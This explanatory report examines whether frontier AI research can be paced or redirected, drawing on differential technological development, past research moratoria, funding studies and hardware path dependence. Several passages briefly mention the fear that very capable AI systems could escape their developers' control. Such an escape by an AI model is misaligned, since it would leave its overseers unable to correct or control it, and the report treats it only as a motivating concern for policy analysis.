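# Can AI research be redirected or slowed? The feasibility of changing its course

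## What does it mean to redirect AI research, and what makes that feasible?

Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers design, train and test computer systems to do things that people do by thinking, such as writing, programming or proving theorems. Most funding for this research now goes to one family of methods and a small number of companies. Some researchers, officials and company leaders want to change the direction of the research because they fear that people could lose control of very capable systems or use them for cyberattacks and biological weapons. Others want the research to continue as it is or move faster.

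Any attempt to change the course of AI research assumes that people can choose that course. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the size of the risk from AI depends on how people build and govern it, rather than being a fixed chance of disaster. In the book chapter *Differential Technology Development*, Anders Sandberg gives a more general reason to think people have a choice. Inventors can combine existing parts in so many ways that somebody must always decide which combinations to explore.

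### How companies build frontier AI

A paradigm is a shared approach to building AI, with its own methods, hardware and measures of success. The dominant one today relies on large neural networks, programs whose behavior depends on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers. Developers first train a network to predict the next fragment of text in an enormous collection of writing and computer code. After each guess, an algorithm adjusts the numbers to make the right fragment slightly more probable. The network then attempts tasks such as mathematics problems and programming jobs, and the training procedure reinforces whatever led to success. Nobody programs the resulting abilities by hand, which is one reason developers find them hard to inspect. Older AI systems followed logical rules that programmers wrote explicitly. Whole brain emulation, a computer model of a particular brain, would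 depart more radically from today's paradigm.

"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, and the few companies that build them. Those companies need computing capacity, or compute, to train, run and experiment on AI systems. In practice, this means very large numbers of specialized chips in data centers. In a policy paper on US-China competition, Anthropic calls compute the most important ingredient of frontier models.

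AI systems now also contribute to their own development. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that models could barely write a sensible line of code four years earlier and now write most of the code at leading AI companies. Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems do a growing share of the research that produces their successors. Writing code is only part of that research, so the process is incomplete while people still choose the experiments and judge the results. But as AI systems take over more of this work, people have less time to intervene.

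### Direction and speed

Redirecting AI research means changing which paradigm gets the money, talent and compute. The speed of research is how fast the most capable systems improve, whatever the paradigm. A pause reduces that speed by halting the development of systems above some limit, while pacing keeps development below its maximum speed without halting it.

Cryptography has changed direction without slowing down. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break nearly all of the encryption in use today, so cryptographers have moved effort to methods designed to withstand such machines. Sandberg describes the US National Security Agency, Google and others racing to put those methods in place in time. The plan did not require anyone to slow down quantum computing either.

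The proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) would change only the speed of AI research. Companies would improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that the work of preventing risks could keep up. They could keep building the same kind of model by the same methods, and Amodei expects that progress "will still seem fast."

Redirecting research and slowing it often mix in practice. A government that moved most of the world's AI chips to an immature paradigm would also slow the frontier, at least for a time. Slowing research can also change its direction. Michael Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, thinks it plausible that public opposition to nuclear power made some kinds of nuclear technology too expensive to develop, so engineers explored far fewer designs than they might have.

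### Differential technological development

Differential technological development means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, or delaying the dangerous ones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in *Existential Risks* (2002). He argued that the world probably cannot prevent a feasible technology with large commercial potential, because there are many independent powers and surveillance is limited. An imperfect ban may be good enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but a single breach could be fatal if the technology is tiny robots that copy themselves in the wild. People can still influence how fast technologies develop and, to some extent, in what order. In biotechnology, that would mean promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

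Bostrom qualified his pessimism about bans, saying it applied "at least" to technologies that need no rare materials or large manufacturing plants. Frontier AI needs large plants, both to make the chips and to house them, so it may be easier to restrain than his general argument implies. Restraint could become harder over time, however. Nielsen points out that small teams with modest resources can often outperform a system that took an enormous team to build a few years earlier.

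Timing matters even if every important technology eventually arrives. Bostrom later conjectured that they all will, unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases. Sandberg discusses this "technology completion conjecture" in his chapter and uses vaccination to show why order would still matter. He argues that if people had developed vaccines before long-range sea voyages began, the New World would have escaped its massive pandemics.

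Twenty years after Bostrom's paper, Jonas Sandbrink, Hobbs, Jacob Swett, Allan Dafoe and Sandberg (2022), in *Differential technology development*, recast the idea as advice for governments, philanthropic funders and companies. They took climate policy as their model because deliberate support is helping low-emission energy, a protective technology, overtake a harmful one. They distinguished safety, defensive and substitute technologies. A safety technology modifies the dangerous technology itself, as code locks do for nuclear weapons. A defensive technology leaves the danger unchanged but reduces the damage, as a vaccine does against a pathogen. A substitute delivers the same benefits with less risk. In these terms, a method for making today's language models behave reliably is a safety technology, while a safer paradigm that replaced them would be a substitute.

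Sandbrink and his co-authors say the approach is useful in practice only if people can anticipate or identify what a technology will do and can intervene in the relative timing of technologies. They found both "sometimes viable." The original abstract of *Differential technology development* called the approach a "principle" and added that it could help even late in the spread of a harmful technology. A later revision calls it a "consideration," one way among others to generate policy options. The peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024), changed the name again but kept both conditions and the same verdict.

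The dangers of a technology can sometimes be anticipated, and Sandberg's chapter describes when this is easier. It helps if the danger follows from a defining feature of the technology. Physicists could tell from the energies involved that nuclear weapons would be more destructive than conventional ones, long before anyone built them. It also helps if the technology improves in small steps or spreads slowly. Anticipation can also fail badly, as it did in the 1960s, when Soviet military censors saw no reason to withhold Pyotr Ufimtsev's work on surfaces that do not reflect radar. American engineers translated his book and used it for the stealth bomber. Sandberg is least hopeful about general-purpose technologies, whose effects are unpredictable and mixed. AI is plainly one of these, although he considers some misuses of language models, such as scams and disinformation, very foreseeable.

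He expects research policy to have the most effect when a field is understudied or when policy can improve a technical core that already exists. Entirely new tools may take too long, fail, or end up too specialized to spread. This is a reason to make existing models safer rather than replace the dominant paradigm with one that hardly works yet.

Nielsen doubts that the category of protective technology is defined well enough to guide funding. Many analysts thought that Ronald Reagan's "Star Wars" missile shield, though apparently defensive, would make an American first strike more likely. A country could develop a vaccine so that it can use the disease as a weapon. Some well-informed people tell Nielsen that brain-computer interfaces are "obviously" protective, and others that they are obviously dangerous. Bostrom's 2002 paper lists superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability,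 among the technologies worth hastening, on the grounds that it would help against other dangers such as nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people would now class work on superintelligence that way, though he finds it plausible that such systems may prove essential for protective work. If experts cannot agree on which technologies are protective, they will struggle to agree on how to redirect AI research.

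He has two further reservations. The first, a political one, is that the approach treats more technology as the cure for technology, and so shifts power toward the people who build it. The second concerns what he calls the safety loop. Markets reward safety when the harm to customers is immediate and visible. After three de Havilland Comet airliners crashed within a year, for example, other manufacturers quickly learned to build safer jets. Markets do much worse when harms are slow, diffuse or hard to measure, or when they fall on third parties. Many of the feared harms from AI fit this description, so commercial demand alone is unlikely to protect against them.

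Nielsen is nevertheless more favorable to bans than Bostrom was. He compares them to house locks, which are worth having even though they won't stop a determined burglar. He also disputes that a technology's commercial potential is fixed, since public sentiment can change it radically.

### The levers

Funding is the most familiar way to redirect research. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom wrote of "turning funding spigots on or off," and Sandberg observes that academic research follows money readily, perhaps too readily. But a funder controls only its own money. In 1996 the United States barred federal support for research that destroys human embryos, but private and state funders kept the field going. Frontier AI companies get their money from investment and sales, so a public research council has little influence over them. It has more influence in universities, where a new paradigm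 could start.

Compute is easier for outsiders to control, because chips are physical objects and few firms can make the best ones. The supply chain is especially narrow at ASML, a Dutch company with a de facto monopoly on advanced photolithography, the process that prints circuits onto chips. In 2018 the United States pressed ASML to restrict sales to China, and Nielsen thinks a rival might need well over a decade to replicate its position. Semafor reported in January 2026 that Amodei also favors controls on chip exports to China. Such controls slow one country relative to another but do little to redirect research, since a chip that trains one kind of neural network can usually train another.

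Law can prohibit an activity, license it, or make developers pay for the harm they cause. Sandberg finds that bans affect research and commerce more than they affect the technology itself, because researchers mostly work in the open and need grants and prestige, and businesses try to avoid lawsuits. Besides legal authority, regulators need technical competence, administrative capacity and the ability to build political support, according to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review. Even a capable regulator might not choose to spread research more widely. In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, the economist Joshua Gans (2024) modeled two competing research paths with uncertain harms and found a motive to concentrate further on harmful technologies, contrary to the usual intuition in favor of diversifying.

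Scientists and companies can also withhold results, or treat certain work as disreputable. Secrecy has had some success. Sandberg reports that US secrecy orders on patents reduced later invention even after the government lifted them. But American export controls on encryption largely failed in the 1990s because algorithms and code cross borders easily, as a new AI training method would. Professional norms have a wider effect than formal secrecy. For example, the taboo against biological weapons appears to limit their spread, although no treaty body enforces the ban.

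Finally, researchers choose whom to work for. A skilled researcher who leaves a frontier company for a group with another approach redirects research directly. One who only resigns may change little if the employer can hire a replacement or give the work to an AI system. Researchers have more influence when they act together. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of frontier companies asked the US government to support an international effort to pace AI, but they did not threaten to stop work. The AI Daily Brief noted the complaint that the industry was asking Washington to halt something the industry could, in theory, halt itself.

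### Five conditions for feasibility

A change of course is feasible if people can bring it about and keep it going with the powers they have or could plausibly obtain. It is desirable if it would make the world better. Someone who shares Bostrom's 2002 view that an early superintelligence would reduce other risks might oppose a pause even if governments could easily enforce one. Desirability still affects feasibility, because people rarely adopt or keep a measure they believe does harm.

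Sandberg's review of past bans provides much of the material for a test. He concludes that bans can work when the necessary infrastructure is large, expensive and visible, when few people want the technology, or when there is a single point of decision. They tend to fail when the technology is cheap and easy to hide, when the incentives to get it are strong, or when many parties are involved. Frontier AI does well on infrastructure and badly on demand. Together with the arguments about timing, these patterns suggest five conditions:

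1. Someone holds a lever. A particular government, funder, company or group of researchers must control something that the work cannot do without.
2. Those who must comply gain from the measure, or someone can compel them. Human reproductive cloning was easy to restrict because hardly anyone wanted it. Frontier AI has eager customers and investors.
3. The number of parties who must agree is manageable. Suppose that each of *n* developers has an independent probability *p* of going ahead regardless. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 5 percent, that comes to about 23 percent for five developers and 92 percent for fifty.
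4. Others can check compliance. A data center full of chips is hard to hide, whereas a few people testing a new algorithm on a handful of machines are not.
5. The measure works soon enough and lasts long enough. The historian of science David Collingridge described the difficulty of the first part: early on, people know too little about a technology's effects to control it well, and by the time they know more, it has become hard to change. As for duration, none of the bans that Sandberg reviewed was watertight. A delay can still succeed if it holds for as long as the protective work takes.

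Promoting a safer technology is easier than restraining a dangerous one. Sandberg uses the same reasoning about independent actors to argue that restraint fails if a single party defects, whereas a useful project goes ahead if a single funder believes in it, even when all the others wrongly turn it down. Funding research on another paradigm doesn't require inspecting a rival's data centers, and it meets less political resistance than a prohibition. But a safer paradigm reduces the danger only if developers adopt it in place of the old one. They will do so if it serves them about as well. If it doesn't, someone has to make them switch, which involves all the requirements of restraint.

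## Has research been held back or redirected on purpose before?

Grace (2022) argues in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that history contradicts the common assumption that a valuable technology will arrive whatever anyone does. She lists technologies that she guesses have substantial economic value, but whose research or uptake has been far slower than it could have been because of worries about safety or ethics. They include nuclear power, fracking, genetically modified food, gene drives (engineered genes that spread through a wild population), geoengineering, human cloning and large parts of medical research. By her account, the US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection was killing 500,000 people a year worldwide.

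Grace also gives an example of an unintended delay. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mold on bacteria in 1928, but no one made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939. In 1930 alone, about 300,000 Americans died of bacterial illnesses. She reasons that if such a large need could go unmet for eleven years, the economic forces behind a technology are weaker than people commonly think.

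Her list mixes slow research with slow adoption. Several European countries banned fracking, but American companies kept improving the technique and came to produce most of their country's oil and gas with it. The bans limited where fracking was used but did little to slow its development. The strep A ban and human cloning are closer to what changing the course of AI would require, because the research itself stopped or barely began.

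Grace thinks that restraint by many countries at once rarely requires anything like a world government. Almost everyone refrains from eating sand because almost nobody would gain from it, and people avoid wearing Victorian dress in the street because others would find it odd. Governments can likewise adopt similar rules, each for its own reasons. She notes that few countries pursue the genetic modification of people, though it might make them more competitive and no explicit agreement among them forbids it.

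The comparison with sand works for AI only if developers believe they would lose by going ahead. Grace reports that in surveys, the median machine learning researcher gave AI a 5 to 10 percent chance of destroying humanity. A company could accept that figure and still expect to profit. In her simple models of AI races, the best choice depends heavily on such probabilities.

A list of slow technologies also doesn't show how much any one restriction achieved or why it ended. Some cases from biology are more informative on both points.

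### The recombinant DNA moratorium

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria. People worried that a laboratory working with this recombinant DNA might accidentally create a new disease. According to *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*, they worried partly because biochemists did most of the work and had less experience than microbiologists in handling biological hazards.

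In April 1974 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg met a small group of colleagues, including James Watson and David Baltimore, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Their open letter, published in *Science* that July, asked researchers everywhere to suspend only two types of experiment. As *Trust in Science* describes them, the first would put genes for antibiotic resistance or bacterial toxins into DNA that copies itself. The second would combine self-copying DNA with DNA from animal viruses, including viruses that cause cancer.

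The group had no legal power and relied on its standing in the profession. Many scientists protested, but compliance was universal, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, which describes the moratorium as the first voluntary one in the history of science.

Scientists knew that caution would slow their work. At an earlier conference on the hazards of laboratory viruses, Francis Black of Yale had warned that precautions "will inevitably reduce the number of grants available" and delay the control of cancer. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* records his view that researchers who believed in that goal should accept some risk.

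The moratorium ended after seven months. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, and replaced most of the ban with containment rules that required stronger physical and biological barriers for riskier experiments. An advisory committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, met immediately afterward and recommended that the NIH use the conference's proposals as guidelines. The moratorium had begun as a request between colleagues, and the committee's recommendation was a step toward making restrictions a condition of public funding.

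Compliance was easy because the field was small, the ban covered only certain experiments, and the people who had to stop could expect to help write the rules for starting again. They also gave up little money. Stanford filed for a patent on the basic techniques in November 1974, in the middle of the moratorium, and the biotechnology company Genentech was founded in 1976. Asilomar is therefore good evidence that researchers can stop together for a few months, but much weaker evidence about whether they would have stayed stopped once companies and investors depended on the work.

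Time's *DOOMSDAY* found only one precedent for such self-policing, in 1939, when a handful of physicists asked colleagues to stop publishing atomic data that might help Germany. Grace describes how Leo Szilard and others made this easier to accept by having journals keep a record of who had discovered what, so that scientists who stayed silent would not lose the credit. But the physicists were restraining only publication, and the research itself sped up and produced the atomic bomb.

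A more formal restraint, the Biological Weapons Convention, took effect on March 26, 1975, a month after the Asilomar conference (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*). The treaty bound states and has lasted far longer than Asilomar's restraints, but the Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous weapons program in breach of it.

### Later restraint in biology

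Biologists have since used the Asilomar method again. When the gene-editing tool CRISPR made it practical to alter human embryos, scientists held informal discussions, published a call for a ban on certain uses, and then organized a larger conference. *Trust in Science* explicitly compares the two cases. This time, professional disapproval did not stop a scientist in China from using CRISPR on embryos that became living babies. Grace notes that the state imprisoned him, and few others have openly followed his example.

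Some gain-of-function research makes a virus more dangerous or more transmissible to learn how it might become so in nature. In October 2014, after accidents with dangerous microbes at federal laboratories, the White House halted new federal funding for this disputed work on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. It asked scientists with existing grants or other funding to stop voluntarily.

The halt affected only about twenty projects at first, and the NIH soon exempted several of them. It lasted about five times as long as the recombinant DNA moratorium, ending in December 2017 when the government replaced it with a special review of risky proposals. Few of the laboratories could have continued without federal grants, and no industry was waiting for the results. The review did not settle the dispute, and in May 2025 President Donald Trump ordered a new suspension of federal funding for dangerous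 gain-of-function work.

Scientists have tried to restrict work on mirror life before the technology exists. Many biological molecules could come in left-handed and right-handed versions, but living things use only one version of each. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite versions. In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had been working toward mirror cells themselves, warned in *Science* that immune systems might fail to recognize such an organism and that it might have few natural predators. They asked researchers not to create one, and funders not to pay for the attempt, unless strong evidence emerged that it would be safe.

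They thought that building a mirror bacterium would take at least ten more years. Researchers therefore give up little by holding back, since nobody has to close a laboratory that is close to success or abandon a product. The restraint is still voluntary, and no group has yet had the means to break it.

### The stem cell restrictions

The best measurement of how a restriction affects a field comes from research on human embryonic stem cells. These cells can develop into any cell type in the body, but scientists obtained them by destroying embryos. In August 2001, President George W. Bush allowed federal grants to pay for research on existing cell lines, but not for creating or studying new ones. Private, state and local funders could still support both.

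The policy was milder than a ban, and it gave the field its first clear route to federal money. But mouse cells had contaminated most of the approved lines, which made them less useful for medicine. Scientists who worked with both approved and unapproved lines had to run separate laboratories.

Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, used citations to estimate the effect. They took 16 founding papers on human embryonic stem cells, which an NIH report had identified just before Bush's decision. They then counted how many later papers cited them each year, separating American authors from those elsewhere. They treated each citation as a sign that someone was building on the original work.

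The American share might have fallen anyway, for example because other countries were investing more in science. Furman and colleagues therefore needed a field that Bush's decision left alone. They chose RNA interference, a method of switching genes off. It had also begun with an American breakthrough in 1998 and attracted similar excitement, and its researchers could not easily swap places with stem cell researchers. The comparison amounts to a ratio of ratios:

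effect = (change in American ÷ foreign citations, stem cells) ÷ (change in American ÷ foreign citations, RNA interference)

Each change is the ratio after the policy divided by the ratio before it. A result of 1 would mean the policy had no effect, and 0.41 would mean American output was 59 percent below the expected level. The full statistical model also adjusted for the age of each founding paper, its general popularity and the calendar year.

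American research fell 51 percent short in 2001 and about 59 percent short in 2002 and 2003. The shortfall averaged 29 percent from 2004 to 2007, and by 2007 it was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Barack Obama removed the restriction in March 2009, but American scientists had largely worked around it by then.

American stem cell researchers recovered by raising private money and by working with scientists in countries with looser rules. Researchers at the 25 leading universities, who could raise private money, recovered almost completely after 2003, while those at other institutions recovered only in part. Harvard founded a stem cell institute in 2004 that had attracted about $50 million from donors by 2006. Papers by teams of American and foreign scientists fell behind in 2001 but not afterward. State governments also promised money, but little of it had arrived when the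 recovery began.

The size of the fall is less certain than these percentages make it seem. Bush announced his decision in August 2001, so much of that year's drop must have come from doubt about what he would do, as Furman and colleagues acknowledge. They got similar results when they used neighboring papers in the same journals as the comparison, but when they used research on adult and animal stem cells, the American shortfall was significant only in 2002 and 2003.

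They distrust that last comparison because researchers could easily move between the two kinds of stem cell work. That ease of movement is encouraging for anyone who wants to redirect research. If scientists left embryonic cells for adult or animal ones, the policy moved effort to a substitute as well as reducing it. But we can't tell from the citation counts how many scientists switched.

### What it costs to move a scientist

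Bush's policy made one line of research harder to fund. A government can also offer money for a different line, and Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, estimated how much it would have to offer. He studied a type of NIH competition that sets aside money for a particular subject, such as therapy for opioid abuse or brain tumors in children. *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented* (Myers 2019), his summary for general readers, gives the usual sum as $2 million to $3 million per competition. NIH staff often use these competitions to fund subjects that scientists have neglected when proposing their own ideas.

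Myers first needed a measure of how far each scientist would have to move. An algorithm compared the scientist's earlier publications with the text of the competition and gave most weight to rare topics that appeared in both. He then looked at who applied. His data contained more than 20 million pairings of a scientist with a competition, and in a typical pairing the chance of an application was about one in 1,800. In simplified form, his model is:

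appeal of a competition = *a* × similarity to past work + *b* × money available − *c* × expected rivals + other features

The ratio *a*/*b* gives the price of moving, the extra money that makes up for a given loss of similarity. If a competition has some unmeasured attraction, many scientists will apply at once, and it will look as if they prefer to have more rivals. Myers therefore used the number of rivals that a scientist could have predicted instead of the number who actually applied.

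The similarity of a scientist's work to a topic mattered far more than money. *Nudging science in new directions* (American Economic Association, 2020) reported that being among the 1 percent of scientists closest to a topic had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. Myers found that moving a scientist by one standard deviation of similarity would take a fourfold increase in funding.

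An example from the appendix to Myers's *The Elasticity of Science* shows how small that move is. A virologist has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. A closely related next project would be a trial of a dengue vaccine in the same species. A project one standard deviation further away would test a DNA vaccine against an immunodeficiency virus, still in monkeys. According to the estimate, the virologist would need about four times the expected funding to find the DNA vaccine project as attractive as the dengue trial.

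In an earlier abstract of the study, reprinted by the economics blog Marginal Revolution in *The elasticity of science* (2018), Myers gave the fourfold increase as an extra $1 million a year. This implies a grant rising from about $330,000 to about $1.33 million. At that price, moving 1,000 scientists from one monkey vaccine to another would cost $1 billion a year. Myers estimates that what he calls a 30 percent change in a scientist's work would take roughly $4 million per scientist, more than the NIH awards under any of its common types of grant.

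The NIH pays much smaller premiums than these, with targeted awards that Myers found were only about 8 to 22 percent larger than ordinary ones, depending on the comparison. The competitions can still attract applicants because some scientists already work on related topics. Myers compared applicants of equal quality whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated budget limits, to test whether winning changed what they did. The winners published more, and their papers were closer to the goals of the competition. Both effects faded after four to five years.

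Targeted funding may still be worth the money. The published study suggests that the competitions attract more productive scientists, whose output may more than cover the additional cost. But given Myers's results, a modest grant program seems unlikely to turn many established researchers toward a new paradigm and keep them there.

Redirecting AI researchers could cost more or less than redirecting biologists. A biologist who changes topic may need new laboratory equipment, and a single piece often costs more than $100,000, whereas much of an AI researcher's knowledge of programming and statistics would carry over. But frontier companies offer pay and compute that few public funders can match. Students may be cheaper to attract than established scientists, since they have not yet specialized. Myers knew of no grant that paid scientists simply to change their focus, so funders have hardly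 tried the most direct method.

### Do these cases tell us anything about AI?

Examples chosen to show that restraint is possible tend to be the cases where people showed it. Restraint was also easier in these cases than it would be in frontier AI. Recombinant DNA was not yet an industry in 1974. Gain-of-function research had no customers, and mirror life still has none. Many of the laboratories depended on public money, so one funder could change what they did. Stem cell research had more private funding, roughly equal to its public funding, and it recovered within a few years. If anything, the cases suggest that restraint weakens as other sources of money appear.

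Nuclear power and genetically modified crops, both on Grace's list, had large companies behind them, but public opposition still slowed them in many countries. The historical record may also be missing successful efforts to stop a technology. A technology abandoned early leaves few documents and no products, and historians may later conclude that it did not work. Counting only famous technologies would then make progress look harder to stop than it is.

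Nielsen's point that a technology's commercial potential is not fixed applies to AI too. An AI system would be a poor investment, however capable it was, if its makers expected it to escape their control. This is the strongest part of Grace's case, but it depends on developers coming to expect this before they build the system.

The reply is good enough to defeat the claim that valuable technology always arrives at full speed. It doesn't supply a precedent for stopping a general-purpose technology that companies are already selling on a huge scale, and none of the cases here does so either. Measured against the five conditions for feasibility, they compare with AI as follows:

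| Case | Someone holds a lever | Those who must comply gain, or someone can compel them | Few parties | Others can check | Soon enough and long enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Partly: professional standing | Yes | Yes | Partly: colleagues and journals | Yes: until containment rules were ready |
| Stem cells, 2001–09 | Partly: federal money only | Only for federal grants | No: many other funders | Yes, for grants | No: research recovered by 2007 |
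| Gain-of-function, 2014–17 | Yes, for federally funded work | Yes, for federally funded work | Yes | Yes, for grants | Yes: until the new review began |
| Mirror life, since 2024 | Partly: funders and leading scientists | Yes, so far | Yes, so far | Untested | Soon enough; duration unknown |
| Frontier AI | Yes: chips and data centers | No, without new laws or beliefs | Yes, at the frontier for now | Partly: data centers, but not ideas | Late; duration unknown |

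Frontier AI clearly meets the first condition. In that respect it is easier to restrain than stem cell research, because a developer who loses access to advanced chips has few other suppliers, while a scientist who lost a federal grant could look for a donor. Frontier AI meets the third condition only while training the best models remains too expensive for most groups, and the fourth only for work that needs a large data center.

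Berg's colleagues gave up certain experiments for seven months and could expect to resume them under rules they wrote themselves. An AI company that stopped on its own would give up revenue and perhaps its position in the market, with no comparable assurance. The biologists also acted before there were customers to disappoint, an advantage AI developers have already lost.

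## What keeps AI research on its present course?

Revenue is only one of the forces that keep AI research focused on large neural networks. Chips, software, university courses and standard tests have also been developed around these networks, and each makes it easier to start another project of the same kind than a different one. Economists call this path dependence. An early choice makes later alternatives harder to adopt, so a design can stay dominant even if another would have served better.

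Nuclear power is a well-known case. After the Second World War, engineers could build reactors with either ordinary "light" water or heavy water. Gans, drawing on research by the economist Robin Cowan, writes that heavy-water reactors at first cost less to run and were probably safer. But the military used light water in submarines, and private companies built on that experience to design civilian power stations. Other designs fell behind nearly everywhere except Canada, without anyone having to decide that light water was best for civilian power.

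### Chips and software

Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, argues that a research idea can succeed because it suits the available chips and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Hooker calls this winning the "hardware lottery". Deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, lost this lottery for decades before winning it. Researchers invented its central algorithm, backpropagation, in 1963 and reinvented it in 1976 and 1988. By 1989 they had used it to train the type of network that later transformed image recognition. Yet the field did not widely accept deep learning until the 2010s.

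Much of the delay came from the chips. Neural networks depend on multiplying large grids of numbers. The general-purpose processor in an ordinary computer works through instructions one at a time and fetches data through a single channel, which these multiplications quickly overwhelmed. Graphics processing units (GPUs), which manufacturers had developed for video games and film animation, perform many simple calculations at once. Researchers began training neural networks on them in the 2000s. Hooker notes that in 2012 a Google team used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to classify pictures of cats, and that a year later another team did the same task with two such cores and four GPUs.

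Programming languages had also favored the older paradigm. Until the mid-1990s, AI students usually had to master LISP or Prolog, which were well suited to logical rules but awkward for neural networks.

Neural networks now have the hardware advantage. When Hooker wrote, developing a new generation of chip typically cost $30 million to $80 million and took two to three years, which paid off only if the chip's intended use lasted more than three years. Chip designers therefore concentrate on calculations they know customers will still need. Hooker's example of an idea that suffered is the capsule network, a design meant to recognize objects from different angles and to represent how their parts fit together. Its unusual operations ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on GPUs and Google's AI chips. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same concern about text diffusion,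 which generates a whole passage by refining it in steps. Chips optimized for transformers, the design behind most of today's language models, could keep researchers from finding out whether diffusion is better in the long run.

Hooker concedes that nobody can rerun history with different chips. Capsule networks might have disappointed on any hardware. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) points out that researchers can also influence what chipmakers build by writing algorithms for new kinds of chips before the chips are widely available, which helps create a market for them. That takes patience and money, which unproven approaches usually don't get.

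### The narrowing of research topics

Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, tested whether the field had become less varied as companies gained weight in it. They searched 1.84 million scientific papers, posted online up to August 2020, for those about AI. An algorithm then sorted the AI papers into topics according to which words appeared together in their abstracts. One of their three measures of diversity works like this:

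diversity = the sum, over all pairs of topics, of (share of topic 1 × share of topic 2 × distance between them)

Two topics are far apart if they rarely appear in the same paper. A field scores high when its papers are spread over many unrelated topics rather than clustered in a few similar ones. Of the other two measures, one was based only on how evenly papers were spread, and the other only on how far apart the topics were.

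On the two measures that take evenness into account, diversity rose strongly after 2012 but stagnated from 2017, even though the number of papers kept growing fast. Some checks with other methods showed a decline in diversity.

Klinger and colleagues also compared equal samples of papers with and without company involvement. The company papers were less diverse on all three measures. They dealt more with language, computer vision, recommendation systems and GPUs, and less with symbolic methods, health and the ethics of AI. Companies accounted for about 10 percent of participation in AI research, ten times their share in other fields.

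But company ownership may not be the main cause of the narrowing. When Klinger and colleagues compared 188 organizations and adjusted for how much each published, they made twelve estimates using the two measures that reflect how evenly research is spread across topics. Only three showed a statistically significant difference between companies and other institutions. The narrowest organizations included MIT, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley as well as Google and Microsoft. The data also end before chatbots became widely used. The scores measure the diversity of topics rather than paradigms, so a paper on medical scans and one on translation count as far apart even if both use deep learning. The field could therefore have been more concentrated on one paradigm than these scores suggest.

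### Benchmarks, careers and capital

Researchers compare AI systems on benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems used to score them. A new approach has to compete with methods that many people have spent years refining, so it will usually score worse at first, even if it has more room to improve. Klinger and colleagues cite concerns that the pressure to set records has harmed AI scholarship.

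Some measures of success are designed around the dominant approach to AI. Perplexity, for example, measures how well a model predicts unseen text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes it as a common yardstick for AI companies and a basis for shared safety standards. He writes that the industry's varied techniques mostly harness one process, training a predictor on a very large amount of data. A system that didn't work by prediction might have no meaningful score. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) supports publishing the figures but notes that they leave out everything developers do after the initial training, and that scores from different model families are hard to compare.

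Career incentives also help keep AI research on its present course. Large technology companies recruit many graduates of the leading universities, employ professors who keep their academic posts, and sponsor free software for deep learning. A student who learns that software can publish sooner and has more employers to choose from. Companies may also discourage criticism of the methods they sell. Klinger and colleagues give the example of Google, which opposed the publication of a paper on the risks of large language models and eventually dismissed two of its leading ethics researchers, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell.

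Companies have also committed enormous sums in advance. Mowshowitz's *AI #192* (2026) reported that Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026), a filing in early November put its quarterly revenue at $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. The filing also disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. At that quarter's rate, the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue. A company with commitments this large needs its revenue to keep growing and can't easily afford a few years of weak sales while it learns to build something else.

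Most of that money buys compute, though, and compute is more adaptable than a reactor. A new paradigm that ran well on GPUs could use existing data centers, while one that needed different chips would make much of the investment worthless. Compute can also be reassigned quickly. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model to more secure systems after early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the computing capacity assigned to models of that class fell by 59 percent in the following week, but the same kind of training on other models of the same kind offset about 85 percent of the reduction.

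### Why an early lead feeds itself

The economic theory of directed technical change explains why research favors one technology over another. Researchers earn more by improving a technology that many customers use, and an improvement is easier to sell if the technology is already good. Each improvement attracts more customers, which raises the reward for the next one.

Gans's model shows how strong this effect can be. Two AI architectures, A and B, each suit some industries better than others. A successful round of research raises an architecture's quality by a fixed amount, Δ. Scientists choose which one to work on, and those who choose the same one share whatever their advance earns. At the start the two offer the same prospects, so half the scientists choose each. Now suppose that A advances in the first round and B, by bad luck, does not. The total rewards available in the second round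 are:

| Result of the second round | Reward for advancing A | Reward for advancing B |
|---|---|---|
| Only that architecture advances | Δ/2 | Δ/4 |
| Both advance | 5Δ/12 | Δ/6 |

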